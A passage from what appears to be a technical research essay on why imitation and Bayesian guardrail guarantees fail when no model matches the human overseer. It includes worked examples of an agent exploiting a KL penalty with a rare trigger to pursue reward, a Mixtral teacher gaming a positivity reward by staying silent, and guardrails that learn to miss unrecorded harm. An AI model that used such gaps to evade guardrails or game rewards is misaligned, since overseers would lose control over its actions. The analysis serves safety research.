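The *discount factor* γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and a value of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a 100-step run. The distance adds up the differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The formula grows only linearly with the length of the run, but errors can still compound and increase the distance itself. If the closest policy errs on 0.1% of steps and never returns to the road after an error, it spends 9% of its discounted time off the road. The distance is then 0.18, and the bound allows a loss of 55 out of a possible 100.

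Since a misspecified learner has to make some mistakes, the same paper argues that it must interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. Practising from the expert's states isn't always enough. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point and still be unable to reach that point. The researchers therefore recommend also practising from states that a good policy in the robot's own class would visit.

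### Making assumptions about the environment instead

In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) remove the requirement that the expert belong to a known class. They think human feedback is unlikely to come from a simple policy. Their method uses only recorded demonstrations and assumes an environment in which, for every policy, the expected future reward of each action is a weighted sum of features the designer knows.

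The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert's recorded actions outscore the learner's by the most, then shifts the learner towards actions that score well under those weights, and repeats. By assumption, some weights give the true values of the learner's actions. So if no weights make the expert score much better than the learner, the learner is almost as good as the expert.

This is a substantial gain for a designer who doubts that any simple policy describes the overseer. But the assumption about the environment is strong, and the designer has to check it without seeing the rewards. If losing an irreplaceable file greatly reduces the reward and no feature records whether a backup exists, the assumption fails for the same reason that realizability did. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With ten features and γ at 0.99, it takes about a billion samples, ignoring constants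 and logarithms, to get within 1 of the expert's total reward, out of a possible 100.

If the learner can query the expert, a weaker assumption is enough. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) require only that the class contain the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the expert acts from then on. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If a supervisor files documents in either of two equally good folders depending on mood, predicting the choice is hard, but the value function rates both folders equally. Viano, Moulin and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone aren't enough under this assumption. Moulin and colleagues avoid that limit by assuming that the features fit the values of every policy, including those the learner tries.

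In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues' method did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of queries in the theorem grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in a run. With 100 steps, two actions, 1,000 candidate value functions, a total reward of at most 1 and a regret of 0.1, the theorem gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ queries, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

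### Stopping when candidates disagree

An imitator can also limit its losses by stopping. In *Learning When to Stop*, the system sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states in a new one. It has to be *complete*, meaning that it rarely stops in the training environment, and *sound*, meaning that in the new environment it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. When the expert is in the class and deterministic, the method is as follows:

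1. Keep every policy that matches all the demonstrations.
2. Choose one of them to act and a small set of others as *validators*.
3. Act until any validator disagrees, then stop.

A few validators are enough. If we draw the expert's policy and 99 validators at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the expert's has at most a 1% chance of being first. The proof extends this to any fixed policy that matches the demonstrations, which includes the expert's if it is in the class.

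If the expert isn't in the policy class, the first step may eliminate every policy. A modified version penalises disagreement with the demonstrations instead of ruling policies out, and its guarantees weaken as the best-in-class error grows. Suppose a supervisor approves deleting a file only if it has a backup. Every file in training has a backup, and no file in the new environment does. If every policy in the class ignores context, those that fit the training data approve all deletions, so the validators never disagree and the agent never stops. The best-in-class error, which counts the worse of a policy's errors in the two environments, is 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, this method is safe only if some candidate policy disagrees at the right moment.

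The definition of soundness also treats stopping as harmless. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### Why a small average error is not a safety guarantee

All these bounds limit an average over requests or runs, and that average can be low even when the error rate on rare, dangerous cases is high, as in the file supervisor example. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the overall error must be at most 0.001% to guarantee an error of at most 1% on the dangerous requests. With 1,000 rules, guaranteeing that overall error requires about 990,000 examples under realizability. Without realizability, about 212 billion examples are needed just to get within 0.001 percentage points of the best-in-class error, which may itself be far too high.

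Guarantees about whole runs have the same weakness. A lemma that Foster and colleagues use implies that, for any catastrophe,

P(imitator causes it) ≤ 2 × P(human causes it) + D²(imitator, human)

Suppose the human would cause a given harmful outcome once in a billion runs, and the smallest D² between the human and any policy in the class is 0.0001. Even with unlimited data and a C of 1, the guarantee can't rule out a one in 10,000 chance that the imitator causes that outcome. If C is 100, it can't rule out a one in 100 chance. If the human were in the class, more demonstrations would reduce the imitator's D² towards zero, but reducing it to one in a billion would take about 20 billion demonstrations.

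The best-in-class policy may be the more dangerous choice. In the lawsuit example, candidate A is closest to the supervisor by Hellinger distance, but it deletes 99% of the files on the day when the supervisor would keep them all. Candidate B is slightly wrong almost every day but perfectly safe on that day. Behaviour cloning fails the agnostic standard by picking B, and that choice protects the evidence. If B had also been wrong about lawsuits, neither method could have protected the evidence.

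A designer can make the average reflect the stakes, because Kearns and colleagues' definition allows any loss with a limited range. If wrongly deleting a file without a backup counts as 1,000 and any other mistake counts as 1, then for the original supervisor "always approve" has an average loss of 190 and "always refuse" has 0.77. About 2,100 examples are enough to avoid a rule as bad as "always approve", even in a class of 1,000 rules. The best context-blind agent now refuses every deletion, which is safe but useless. To apply these weights, the designer must know which logged files had backups, and it is usually better to give the model that information too.

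## Checking what a Bayesian learner does when every model of the human is wrong

Agnostic learners look for the rule in their class that makes the fewest mistakes, so none of the rules has to be true. A Bayesian learner, such as Cohen and colleagues' imitator, can only shift probability among its candidate models. If every candidate is wrong, the probabilities still have to add up to one, so the learner ends up believing something false and usually becomes certain of it.

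### Where the weight goes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior weight ends up on the candidate models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the class contains the truth, the only such model is the truth itself.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Each decision multiplies the odds between two candidates, A and B, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. After n decisions, starting from equal weights, we get roughly

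weight of A / weight of B ≈ exp(n × [D(human‖B) − D(human‖A)])

The original file supervisor approves 77% of requests overall, and two context-blind candidates approve 70% and 90%. The 70% candidate's KL divergence from the supervisor is lower by 0.059 per decision, so after 1,000 decisions the odds in its favour are around 5 × 10²⁵ to one. Yet it predicts 70% approval for files without a backup, where the true rate is 5%. The odds only compare the two candidates, and they could be just as long if both predicted the supervisor very poorly.

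Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version for very large classes. Its main conditions are demanding when the data come from a person:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, as in agnostic learning.
- The smallest KL divergence is finite, so the nearest candidate gives some probability to everything the person does. Deterministic candidates fail this test as soon as each of them has made one wrong prediction.
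- The prior gives enough weight to candidates close to the nearest one.
- The class is not too complex.

A learner that acts can also affect its own data. The imitator does this because it sees the person's choice only when it queries. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that their actions do not always converge.

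### When two models are equally wrong

Berk also gave an example in which the weights never converge. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) has a simple case with two candidates, which can be read as "approves 20%" and "approves 80%". The supervisor's true approval rate is 50%, so both are equally wrong. Each approval multiplies the odds on the 80% candidate by four, and each refusal divides them by four. If the supervisor approves 55 of 100 requests, the odds on the 80% candidate are about a million to one. With 45 approvals, the 20% candidate gets the same odds. Odds at least this extreme, in favor of either candidate, occur in 37% of logs of 100 decisions. As the log grows, the favored candidate keeps changing, so the learner never stops switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

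The imitator would eventually stop learning, so it would not swing between the two candidates forever. Suppose α is 0.0001 and the candidates start with equal weight. While both are in the top set, the imitator queries on 60% of requests. Once approvals lead refusals by seven, or the reverse, the losing candidate's weight falls to 1 in 16,385 and it leaves the top set. With only one candidate left, the imitator never queries again and its weights never change. Reaching that lead takes 49 observed decisions on average, and either candidate is equally likely to be the one that remains.

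This case also bears on Cohen and colleagues' conjecture that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes it. Suppose the supervisor approves 49% of requests, so the 20% candidate is nearer than the 80% candidate. The imitator still settles on the 80% candidate 43% of the time. If the bad event is approving more than 600 of 1,000 requests, it is almost impossible under the supervisor or the 20% candidate, but the imitator causes it in about 43% of runs. If the 20% candidate were true, Theorem 2 would limit the chance of it dropping out of the top set to 0.02%.

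So the conjecture needs another condition, such as a clear lead for the nearest candidate or a much smaller α. In this example, reducing the 43% to 1% would take an α of about 10⁻⁶⁹.

### When the learner stays worse than its best model

With an infinite class, a Bayesian learner may never find the best model, however much data it has. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved this with a constructed example. In terms of the file agent, it works as follows:

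1. One good rule mispredicts the supervisor on 20% of files.
2. There are infinitely many bad rules, each wrong on 35%. On easy files (30% of the total) they are all right. On hard files (70%), each of them in effect tosses its own coin.
3. A log of 100 decisions has about 70 hard files. Roughly one bad rule in 2⁷⁰ guesses all of them correctly, and with infinitely many rules there is always one that does.
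4. Under the priors in the theorem, that lucky rule starts with a weight of very roughly 2⁻⁷⁰, but it fits the log perfectly. The good rule's 20 mistakes multiply its weight by about 2⁻⁷².

The lucky rule therefore comes out ahead, and its lead grows with the length of the log. But on new files it is wrong 35% of the time, like every other bad rule. By then, a different rule has fit the longer log better by chance and replaces it.

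The gap between the learner's error and the best rule's can approach 16 percentage points. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, the learner can stay wrong almost 4% of the time, and its long-run average error can't exceed about 8%. Giving the best rule more prior weight doesn't help unless it gets all the weight. In one version of the example, the best model's only flaw is that it assumes mistakes are equally likely on every file, when they occur only on hard ones.

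Grünwald and Langford point out that this failure can't happen if the class is simple enough, for instance if it has a finite VC dimension. A learner that minimises observed mistakes plus a penalty for low prior weight also avoids it. That learner approaches the best rule in the same example, so Bayes' rule causes the failure, not the data. Adding every mixture of the candidates to the class also makes the weights converge, but they may settle on a mixture that makes more mistakes than the best single rule.

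Grünwald and van Ommen found similar trouble in the much more ordinary problem of fitting a line to data. Half of the data points lay exactly on the right line and the other half were scattered around it, but every model assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. People can break that assumption too, as did the students who were consistent on easy lotteries and erratic on hard ones. For about the first 100 examples, the standard Bayesian learner's squared error was around three times that of the best model. It recovered later, but much more slowly when the class included models with up to 100 variables instead of 50. When the assumption about scatter was correct, the extra models did no harm. A designer who enlarges the class to try to include the human may therefore make the learner worse if the human is still outside it.

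### A supervisor who never approves one kind of action

A Bayesian imitator can become dangerous without any of these complications. Suppose a supervisor always approves routine actions and never approves a rare kind that makes up 1% of requests. The class contains two context-blind models with equal prior weights, and α is 0.0001.

| | Routine action | Rare action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval rate | 100% | 0% | 99% |
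| Model A's approval rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Model B's approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| KL divergence of A from the supervisor | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence of B from the supervisor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The imitator goes through these stages:

1. At first, both models are in the top set. The lowest probability of approval is 0.5 and the lowest probability of refusal is 0.01, so the imitator queries with the remaining probability, 0.49.
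2. Each approval it observes multiplies the odds on A over B by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. After 13 approvals, B's weight is 0.00014. After 14, it is 0.00007, which is below α, and B leaves the top set.
3. Only A is left, so the imitator approves with probability 0.99, refuses with probability 0.01 and never queries again. On average, it has handled about 29 requests by then.
4. When a rare action comes up, the imitator approves it with probability 0.99, although the supervisor never would.

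Over the next 100 requests, the imitator has a 63% chance of giving at least one approval that the supervisor would never have given. Over the next 1,000, it gives about ten such approvals. If the class contained the supervisor's policy, the chance of any such approval would be zero for as long as that policy stayed in the top set.

By luck, the imitator may query on a rare action early. There is a 13% chance that at least one of its first 14 observations is a refusal. A refusal multiplies B's relative weight by 50, but about six more approvals cancel this increase.

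Model B encodes ignorance about the supervisor, and on rare actions it is much closer to the supervisor than Model A is. But B predicts the common cases badly, so Bayes' rule shifts the weight to A, the more dangerous model. This follows Berk's theorem, under which the posterior concentrates on the model with the lower average KL divergence.

Choosing a smaller α doesn't solve the problem. With α at 10⁻⁸, model B stays for 27 approvals instead of 14, but even while B remains, the imitator approves half of all rare actions without asking. Adding the supervisor's actual policy solves the problem, even with a prior weight of 0.1%. That policy predicts every observed decision perfectly, so it gains weight relative to both A and B. At the first rare action, the lowest probability of approval is zero, and the imitator queries with probability 0.99.

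The example shows that a designer can't assume the premise of Cohen and colleagues' conjecture holds just because some model is close to the person on average. It doesn't contradict the conjecture, since the nearest model approves rare actions.

### What the Bayesian harm bound covers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an agent's action if the action looks too likely to cause harm. The guardrail keeps weights on a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Its top set follows the same rule as the imitator's. If α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action x,

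P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | x, theory) among theories in the top set

The proof shows that the true theory stays in the top set, so the highest prediction in that set is at least as high as the true theory's. A guardrail that blocks x whenever the right-hand side exceeds some threshold therefore also blocks every x whose true risk exceeds that threshold. If the prior gives the true theory zero weight, no α is small enough to keep it in the top set.

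A second version of the bound applies when the data are independent draws from one distribution. It uses only the theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted harm. Once there are enough data, the true risk is at most that theory's prediction.

They remark that this second version can be adapted when the truth isn't in the class, by replacing the true theory with the theories nearest to it in KL divergence. The same proof then goes through for the nearest theory, but the left-hand side changes with it:

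P(harm | x, nearest theory) ≤ P(harm | x, cautious theory)

This limits only the harm that the nearest theory predicts, and the real risk can be far higher. Suppose about 1% of actions are of a rare kind that always causes harm, the rest never do, and the only two theories are "1% of actions cause harm" and "50% of actions cause harm". The numbers are the same as for the supervisor. The first version puts the risk of a rare action at 1% after 14 harmless outcomes, and the second does so after six, but the real risk is 100%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold therefore allows the action. Later outcomes don't reveal the error, because harm occurs in about 1% of cases, as the theory predicts.

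Even the adapted statement needs more conditions than the remark gives. If two theories are equally near, the learner may never settle on one. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories biased in opposite directions, where the adapted bound covers whichever theory is leading at the time. With an infinite class, the learner may never settle on the nearest model even if that model has plenty of prior weight, as in Grünwald and Langford's example. In the top-set version, the nearest theory can drop out of the top set, as the 20% candidate did in 43% of runs.

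In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and received a reward each time, but any reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the episode. The class contained all 1,024 possible theories, including the true one, so the results don't test misspecification, but they show how caution reduces reward when realizability holds. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent stayed safe but earned little reward. With a large α, the agent often set off the explosion, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

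Bengio and colleagues discuss another problem that arises whenever a person labels the harm. One theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when someone records it. The two make the same predictions until the first recording error, after which the data fit the second theory better. If the recorder is a supervisor who misses a certain kind of harm, the guardrail will gradually learn to miss it too. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the record as a harm, which might stop an agent from deceiving the supervisor but wouldn't correct the supervisor's honest mistakes.

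They list the need for a complete and correct theory as an open problem and hope for bounds that require only partial explanations of the data.

### Staying close to an imitator of a trusted person

Developers often use an imitator to restrain another system. They train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, while penalising it for moving too far in KL divergence from the original model. They hope that an agent that stays close to an imitator of people won't do anything people wouldn't do.

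*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why penalizing an agent's divergence from an imitator can fail to keep the agent close to the person being imitated. Training makes D(person‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps D(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits D(agent‖person). Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. D(person‖imitator) can then be as low as about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

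The main theorem shows that this gap is easy to exploit in new situations, even if the imitator's model class contains a correct model of the person. If the class is all programs, with more weight on shorter ones, then for every program there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The switch takes some extra code, say 20 bits, so the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no data from before the event can reduce that fraction.

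If the event is "a request arrives from the new Lisbon office" and the agent gets the most reward by deleting everything afterwards, it can do so with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. This total doesn't grow with the number of files. Over 10,000 deletions, it comes to about 0.0014 nats per decision, which would look negligible to a developer who tracked only the average.

More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest unprecedented events occur, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one that remains unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A simple trigger is therefore nearly always available. The theorem matters for safety if getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, as they argue it would be for an agent that could seize control of its own reward.

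They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral played both the teacher and the student in a conversation, and they trained the teacher to earn reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20 (using natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing back, which scored as neutral. With a budget of 10, the teacher partly succeeded in doing the same. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers stay silent that often. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the budget-20 version 89% of the time.

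This supports the claim that an agent can easily get an imitator to behave in simple ways that people don't. It doesn't show that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. Mixtral is also only loosely similar to an ideal Bayesian learner.

They propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator's unaided action probabilities instead. While the true policy is in the top set, these probabilities are never higher than the person's own, so D(agent‖cautious imitator) is at least as large as D(agent‖person), and limiting it also limits D(agent‖person). But this fix again assumes realizability. In the rare-action example, once model B is gone, an agent that always approves rare actions has a divergence of 0.01 from the cautious imitator and an infinite divergence from the supervisor.

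### Tempering the weights and checking the predictions

Statisticians have ways of making Bayesian learning less brittle without giving it up. One is to *temper* the posterior by giving the data less influence:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0, the learner ignores the data. In the rare-action example, an η of 0.5 keeps model B in the top set for 27 approvals instead of 14, and an η of 0.1 keeps it there for 135. But the learner still settles on A, because tempering slows learning without changing which model fits best. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that tempering affects predictions in small samples but not in moderate or large ones.

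Their result applies once the sample is large enough for the weights to have concentrated, and tempering can do more before then. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. Ordinary Bayesian learning is scored on how well the weighted mixture of models predicts, and by this measure a mixture of bad models can predict better than the best single model. SafeBayes scores the prediction of one model drawn at random by weight and picks the η with the best expected score, so the mixture's advantage over its individual models doesn't count. In one of their line-fitting examples, the method chose an η of about 0.4, and in most of their experiments with a wrong model it predicted far better than standard Bayes.

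*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains why a small enough η works. The tempered weights then equal those of an ordinary Bayesian learner with a different model class that contains the truth, and the true model in that class corresponds to the nearest model in the original class. So at best, tempering leads the learner to the nearest model. That was the goal in the line-fitting problem, but in the rare-action example the nearest model predicts approval of an action the supervisor would never approve.

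A second safeguard is a *predictive check*, which compares the learner's predictions with what happens. Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as partly such a check. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's assumptions imply that its weights should concentrate quickly, so if they stay spread out, something is probably wrong with the model class. In one line-fitting run, after about 90 examples, the mixture had outpredicted the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the learner's own assumptions.

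In the case of the rare-action supervisor, this check would find nothing wrong, because the weights concentrate after a handful of approvals. Comparing overall approval rates wouldn't help either, because model A's predicted rate and the supervisor's actual rate are both 99%. That comparison would easily catch the imitator that settled on an approval rate of 80% when the supervisor's was 49%, provided someone kept asking the supervisor after the imitator had stopped.

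To catch the rare-action error, the designer has to sort the checks by type of action. Under model A, the supervisor refuses a rare action 1% of the time, so two refusals in a row on rare actions would have a probability of one in 10,000. But if the designer sends a random 1% of requests to the supervisor, only one request in 10,000 is both rare and checked. It takes about 20,000 requests to see two checked rare actions, and by then the imitator has approved nearly 200 others. The designer could find the error faster by checking more of the unusual requests, if the designer knows which ones are unusual. Sorting won't reveal the error if the log doesn't record what separates rare actions from routine ones.

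## Choosing a way to weaken the assumption

Tempering the weights and checking the predictions both leave the model class unchanged. A designer who doubts that any candidate matches the supervisor can also change the proof's assumptions. They can expand the class to include every computable policy, or use models that describe the supervisor only in part. Other proofs replace the assumption about the supervisor with one about the environment, or don't model the supervisor at all. Each option adds its own assumption, so the choice depends largely on which assumption the designer can check.

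### Including every computable policy

A learner that considers every computable policy almost certainly has the supervisor's policy in its class. The weak point is then the prior weight on that policy, as it is for Cohen and colleagues' imitator. This weight is tiny if the policy takes a long program to describe.

Nobody can run this learner exactly, because it would have to know which programs never produce an answer, and no program can determine that in general. A real system has to approximate it. In October 2026, Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, worked out what the approximation can cost. Suppose training brings a system's KL divergence from the ideal learner down to η bits per run. This figure is an average over all the environments in the class, so a large error in one improbable environment hardly affects it. If the shortest program for the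 true environment has K bits, the bound on the total prediction error contains the term

κ × η × 2^K

where κ measures how much more often the deployed system reaches some situations than it did in training. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments come within a constant factor of this.

Suppose the "environment" is a supervisor whose answers the system must predict. If K is 40 (five characters of text), η is a millionth of a bit and κ is 1, the bound on total squared error is about 1.5 million. The squared error can't exceed 2 per step, so the bound is useless for runs shorter than about 760,000 steps.

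### When the person also models the AI

Game theorists call a positive prior weight on the truth a *grain of truth*. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in a repeated game each start with a grain of truth about the others and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy.

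A class that gives every player this grain of truth is hard to build. Suppose the file agent's class contains only supervisors with fixed habits, and the agent learns to stop asking after 20 approvals in a row. A supervisor who works this out may refuse the 20th request so that the agent keeps asking. That supervisor's policy depends on the agent's, so it isn't in the class. The designer can add it, but then the agent's best policy changes, and so does the policy of any supervisor who predicts the agent's.

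The class of all computable policies contains a supervisor who reasons about the agent, as long as a program could reproduce the reasoning. But the ideal learner for that class isn't computable, so it isn't in its own class. If the supervisor had an assistant that reasoned in the same ideal way, their combined policy could also be outside the class. Learners that can run in practice have smaller classes, which may not include a person clever enough to predict the learner.

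Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoid this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program could use the oracle to check whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. In this example, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

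With such an oracle, the best response to beliefs about the class is itself in the class, so agents can have a grain of truth about one another. This solves the membership problem in principle, but the oracle isn't computable. A program can approach its answers in the limit, with no guarantee of when they will be right. The prior weight on any particular person can also still be tiny.

### Describing the person only in part

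A designer may know a few reliable facts about a supervisor and little else. The designer can represent this partial knowledge with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions treated as a single hypothesis, with no weights assigned among them. The agent finds the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives each action, then takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning built on such sets.

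Suppose the file agent finds a file with a 90% chance of being junk, in which case deleting it is worth 1, and a 10% chance of being needed, in which case deleting it costs 20. The supervisor always lets the agent delete junk. Two models of the supervisor differ only in how often they block the deletion of a needed file:

| Action | Attentive supervisor (blocks 95%) | Tired supervisor (blocks 20%) | Worst case |
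|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do as told | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Leave the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete without asking | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

A Bayesian agent asks the overseer if it assigns the attentive model a probability above 47%. An agent whose credal set contains both models leaves the file alone.

The set also includes every mixture of the two models, so it covers any blocking rate from 20% to 95%. The rate can change from one request to the next for any reason, including the agent's own behaviour. The hypothesis therefore holds for a supervisor who tires, or who pays less attention as dangerous requests become rarer, provided their blocking rate never falls below 20%. Asking breaks even at a blocking rate of 55%, so if the designer could show that the supervisor always blocks at least 60%, asking would be worth at least 0.1 and the agent would ask. But if the supervisor is in fact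 attentive, the agent gives up 0.8 on every such file by not asking.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example in which an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema in ways nobody can predict, perhaps in response to the lights themselves. The model fixes the total and leaves the split open. The agent has to learn which credal set is true, and its regret is

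regret = T × (best reward it could guarantee if it knew the true set) − expected total reward earned

Kosoy proves that over T rounds this grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for a family of problems that includes the traffic lights. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to tasks with several steps. If each episode has H steps, S states and A actions, regret after T episodes is of order

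H × √(S³AT)

With ten steps, ten states, two actions and a million episodes, this comes to about 0.45 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The highest reward that can be guaranteed in an episode is 1. Reducing the 0.45 to 0.01 would take two billion episodes. Appel and Kosoy note that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

These theorems still assume realizability, because at least one credal set in the class has to be true. A wide set makes this easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee. If the agent's only hypothesis is "blocks between 20% and 95%", it has no regret even if it never asks and never deletes anything. If the class also contains "blocks between 60% and 95%", and that hypothesis is true, the agent has to earn about 0.1 per file to keep its regret low. Each episode also starts afresh, so the multi-step result doesn't cover a deletion whose effects outlast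 its episode.

Partial descriptions can be harder to learn, too. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis lists the outcomes possible in each situation but gives no probabilities. The learner must predict a set that contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of file, and the supervisor always refuses to delete one of them but may give any answer about the rest. With 1,000 hypotheses that each allow only one answer per situation, the best learner would make at most nine mistakes, but here it can be forced to make 999. Kosoy assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and leaves the case where none is true for later work.

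### A working infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and an unknown process could reset both probabilities before every round. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout. It would keep doing so even if the first machine paid more for a long time, because the process could still lower that machine's probability to 30% in the next round.

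In a second test, one machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance on each pull of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probabilities on whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
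| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times the Bayesian agent's, because it almost always played the worse machine.

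The Bayesian agents' class contained the true world in every case, so this comparison tests a badly chosen prior rather than misspecification. It also doesn't model a person. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds still grow linearly, so the bounds don't guarantee that average regret will shrink, however long the agent runs.

### Why the guarantees may be weak

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi examined what infra-Bayesian theory could prove and called the general guarantees "pretty weak". His criticism starts from a problem with ordinary learning theory: an agent can have low regret on every hypothesis in its class and still fail badly outside that class.

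Suppose a file agent's hypotheses all treat the supervisor's answers as independent flips of a coin that may be biased. The agent could adopt the rule "delete everything once approvals and refusals have strictly alternated for 20 requests, and keep deleting while the alternation continues". Under any of these hypotheses, the probability of such a run is less than two in a million, so the rule adds almost nothing to the agent's regret within the class. But a real supervisor who alternates between a queue of junk files and a queue of contracts would trigger the rule every day.

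Credal sets help if one of them partly describes the pattern. In Matolcsi's example, a bad outcome occurs at every step whose number isn't divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, which is about 61% of steps. The agent has no hypothesis that describes this sequence exactly, but it has one that rules out the bad outcome on multiples of 4 or 9 and allows anything on the other 67% of steps. An adversary bound by that hypothesis could reproduce the sequence by forgoing the bad outcome on only 6% of steps. If the sequence triggered a serious failure, the adversary would use it and the agent would have high regret under that hypothesis, so low regret rules out the failure.

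This argument works only when events are close to the worst that some hypothesis allows. Matolcsi imagines someone who has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. One day the sun comes out and they find a coin in their pocket. None of their hypotheses explains such good luck. Low regret in the worst case doesn't constrain what they do after it, so they could touch the stove even though they know it burns.

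The obvious fix is to add hypotheses that limit the agent's average loss from everything except the stove, but Matolcsi couldn't find a suitable period for the average. A long enough run of bad luck can violate the limit over any fixed period, and an agent can't test a lifetime average until its life is nearly over.

Matolcsi wrote before Kosoy and Appel published their regret bounds. The bounds show how fast an agent can learn, but they still measure regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If the supervisor is much better than that guarantee, the agent can miss out on the extra reward and still have no regret. I would still prefer a credal set to an exact model when tests of human decisions support only a minimum standard, such as "blocks at least 60% of dangerous deletions".

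### Moving the assumption to the environment

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that asks people for help without modelling how they decide. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a Bayesian mixture of possible environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture includes environments that give a reward of −L, where L is large.
2. At each step, the agent calculates the highest average future reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
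3. Otherwise the agent takes the action it expects to be best.
4. At random times, which become rarer, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn what the mentor's way of acting achieves.

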